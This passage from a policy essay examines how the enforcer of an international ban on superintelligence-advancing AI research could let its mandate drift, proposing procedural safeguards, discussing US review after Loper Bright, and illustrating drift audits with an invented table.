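Some such power is necessary. Scher and colleagues give the example of consumer hardware that becomes good at training AI, which would make hidden training easier. They also want to be able to restrict other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, if they start to look like a route to superintelligence. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 20 months after the Salisbury attack to agree to add Novichoks to its schedules. In that time a new training method could spread to every laboratory that wanted it.

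The article's narrow wording does very little to limit the division if the division can redefine restricted research. The part about undermining verification is especially easy to interpret too broadly, because advances in encryption, networking or ordinary computer chips can all make inspection harder. A division that restricted these areas one at a time could end up regulating most of computer science.

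The same power could also gradually weaken the ban, which was Benson-Tilsen's worry about such a committee. Under pressure from researchers, companies and some governments, the division could raise the threshold for what counts as "material" each year without any change to the treaty's text.

The power would be safer if adding methods to the ban and removing them followed different procedures. The division could restrict a new method immediately, but only for a year unless a separate body confirmed the restriction. US drug law similarly lets officials ban a new drug for two years, extendable by one, while they complete the ordinary process. Removing a method from the ban should require advance notice and time for objections, because removal usually can't be undone. The division should also need new evidence before it restricts the same method again. Otherwise, it could renew a temporary ban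 forever. Only the member countries should be able to change the ban's purpose.

### Which safeguards would work

Separating the people who define the ban from those who enforce it removes the easiest way for an enforcer to write its own mandate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, member countries amend the schedules and inspectors apply them. But the enforcer still has to interpret vague terms, and the people who write the definitions may not notice which terms cause trouble. The enforcer should have to send them the cases where the rule works badly.

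Published reasons would help both sides spot mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their tests of AI models classified but publish a computing or capability threshold, so developers know whether they face review. A research enforcer could likewise publish the rule it applied and the size of the effect, but keep the method secret.

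Following precedent makes decisions more predictable but can also preserve mistakes. The State Department's 1993 ruling on Boeing's gyrochip caused trouble for years, and following precedent let the limit in the earlier example slip from 25 percent to 10. Reviewers should compare each project with both the rule and the last decision.

Appeals to an outside body can correct false prohibitions, but researchers won't appeal a decision to clear their own work. If appeals only loosen the ban, they will help erode it. An independent advocate with access to the sealed files should therefore be able to appeal clearances.

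An expiry date would have forced Congress to reconsider the satellite rules, but Congress might have kept them anyway. It has had to renew the Defense Production Act many times, and sometimes widened the act when it did. An expiry date on a whole ban also lets opponents end the ban by blocking a vote. It makes more sense to put expiry dates on the enforcer's additions and surveillance powers, and to leave the core ban in force until lawmakers repeal it.

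Limits on data reuse matter most for the interviews and employment records that Article IX would produce. Tax, immigration and intelligence officials would find them useful, but researchers would stop talking to inspectors if they expected those officials to see the files. The law should bar other agencies from using the files. Lawmakers may want an exception for an immediate threat to life, in which case the enforcer should publish how often officials use it.

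#### Appeals after *Loper Bright*

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishing companies challenged a federal rule that could make them pay for observers on their boats. The Supreme Court used the case to overrule *Chevron* (1984), which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may give weight to the agency's experience.

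If a US ban covered research that would "materially advance" AI, a court would no longer have to accept the enforcer's reading of "materially" just because it was reasonable. This should slow drift in both directions, since a new administration couldn't get automatic deference for a narrower reading either. But Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term, and courts then mainly check that the agency has stayed within its limits. If the ban covered whatever the enforcer "determines to be material", the enforcer would regain most of its power over the definition. Courts also still defer to agencies on questions of fact, such as whether a method really halves training costs.

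The decision might not have helped Anthropic much. The Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from that act's judicial review provisions. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but that case is harder to bring. Other rulings may restrict a ban more. Thorlin (2026) argued in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court decisions left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None of these decisions would let a US court overrule an international treaty body.

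### Measuring drift

The number of prohibited projects is a poor measure of drift. In this invented example, an enforcer reviews 1,000 projects and prohibits 50 every year. Each year, outside auditors re-examine all 50 and a random fifth of the 950 cleared projects.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects prohibited | 50 | 50 |
| Prohibited projects that the ban did not cover | 5 | 20 |
| Covered projects found among 190 cleared ones | 2 | 6 |
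| Estimated covered projects among all 950 cleared ones | 10 | 30 |
| Estimated share of covered projects that the enforcer missed | 18% | 50% |

In year 3 the enforcer stopped four times as many permitted projects as in year 1 and seems to have missed three times as many covered ones, so its mandate was growing and eroding at once. This could happen if the enforcer became stricter with small university teams and more lenient with large companies, so the auditors should also break down the results by type of applicant.

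The rise from 5 to 20 wrongful prohibitions is too large to be chance. The rise from 2 to 6 in the cleared sample could easily be chance, because the numbers are small. To find out, the auditors would need a larger sample, or one with more of the cleared projects that the monitor had given a high probability of being covered.

A second test would have several reviewers classify the same 100 old projects every year, without seeing the earlier decisions. If they prohibit 20 in year 1 and 28 in year 3, and the rule and the files haven't changed, they have probably become stricter. The files should include a record of the methods known at the time, because a saving that was new in year 1 may be ordinary by year 3. The auditors should classify the same projects, since their standards can drift too.

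Some cheaper figures could give an earlier warning:

- the share of staff time that goes to monitoring permitted work
- the share of prohibitions that rely on a catch-all or on an earlier ruling instead of a listed category
- how many requests to narrow the ban succeed, compared with requests to widen it
- how often other agencies ask for the enforcer's files

None of these signs proves that the mandate has drifted. A rise in catch-all prohibitions, for example, may only mean that the list is out of date. Lawmakers should decide in advance which results will trigger an outside review, so that the enforcer can't explain away each bad year. The trigger could be auditors rejecting more than a fifth of the year's prohibitions or estimating that a third of covered projects got through.
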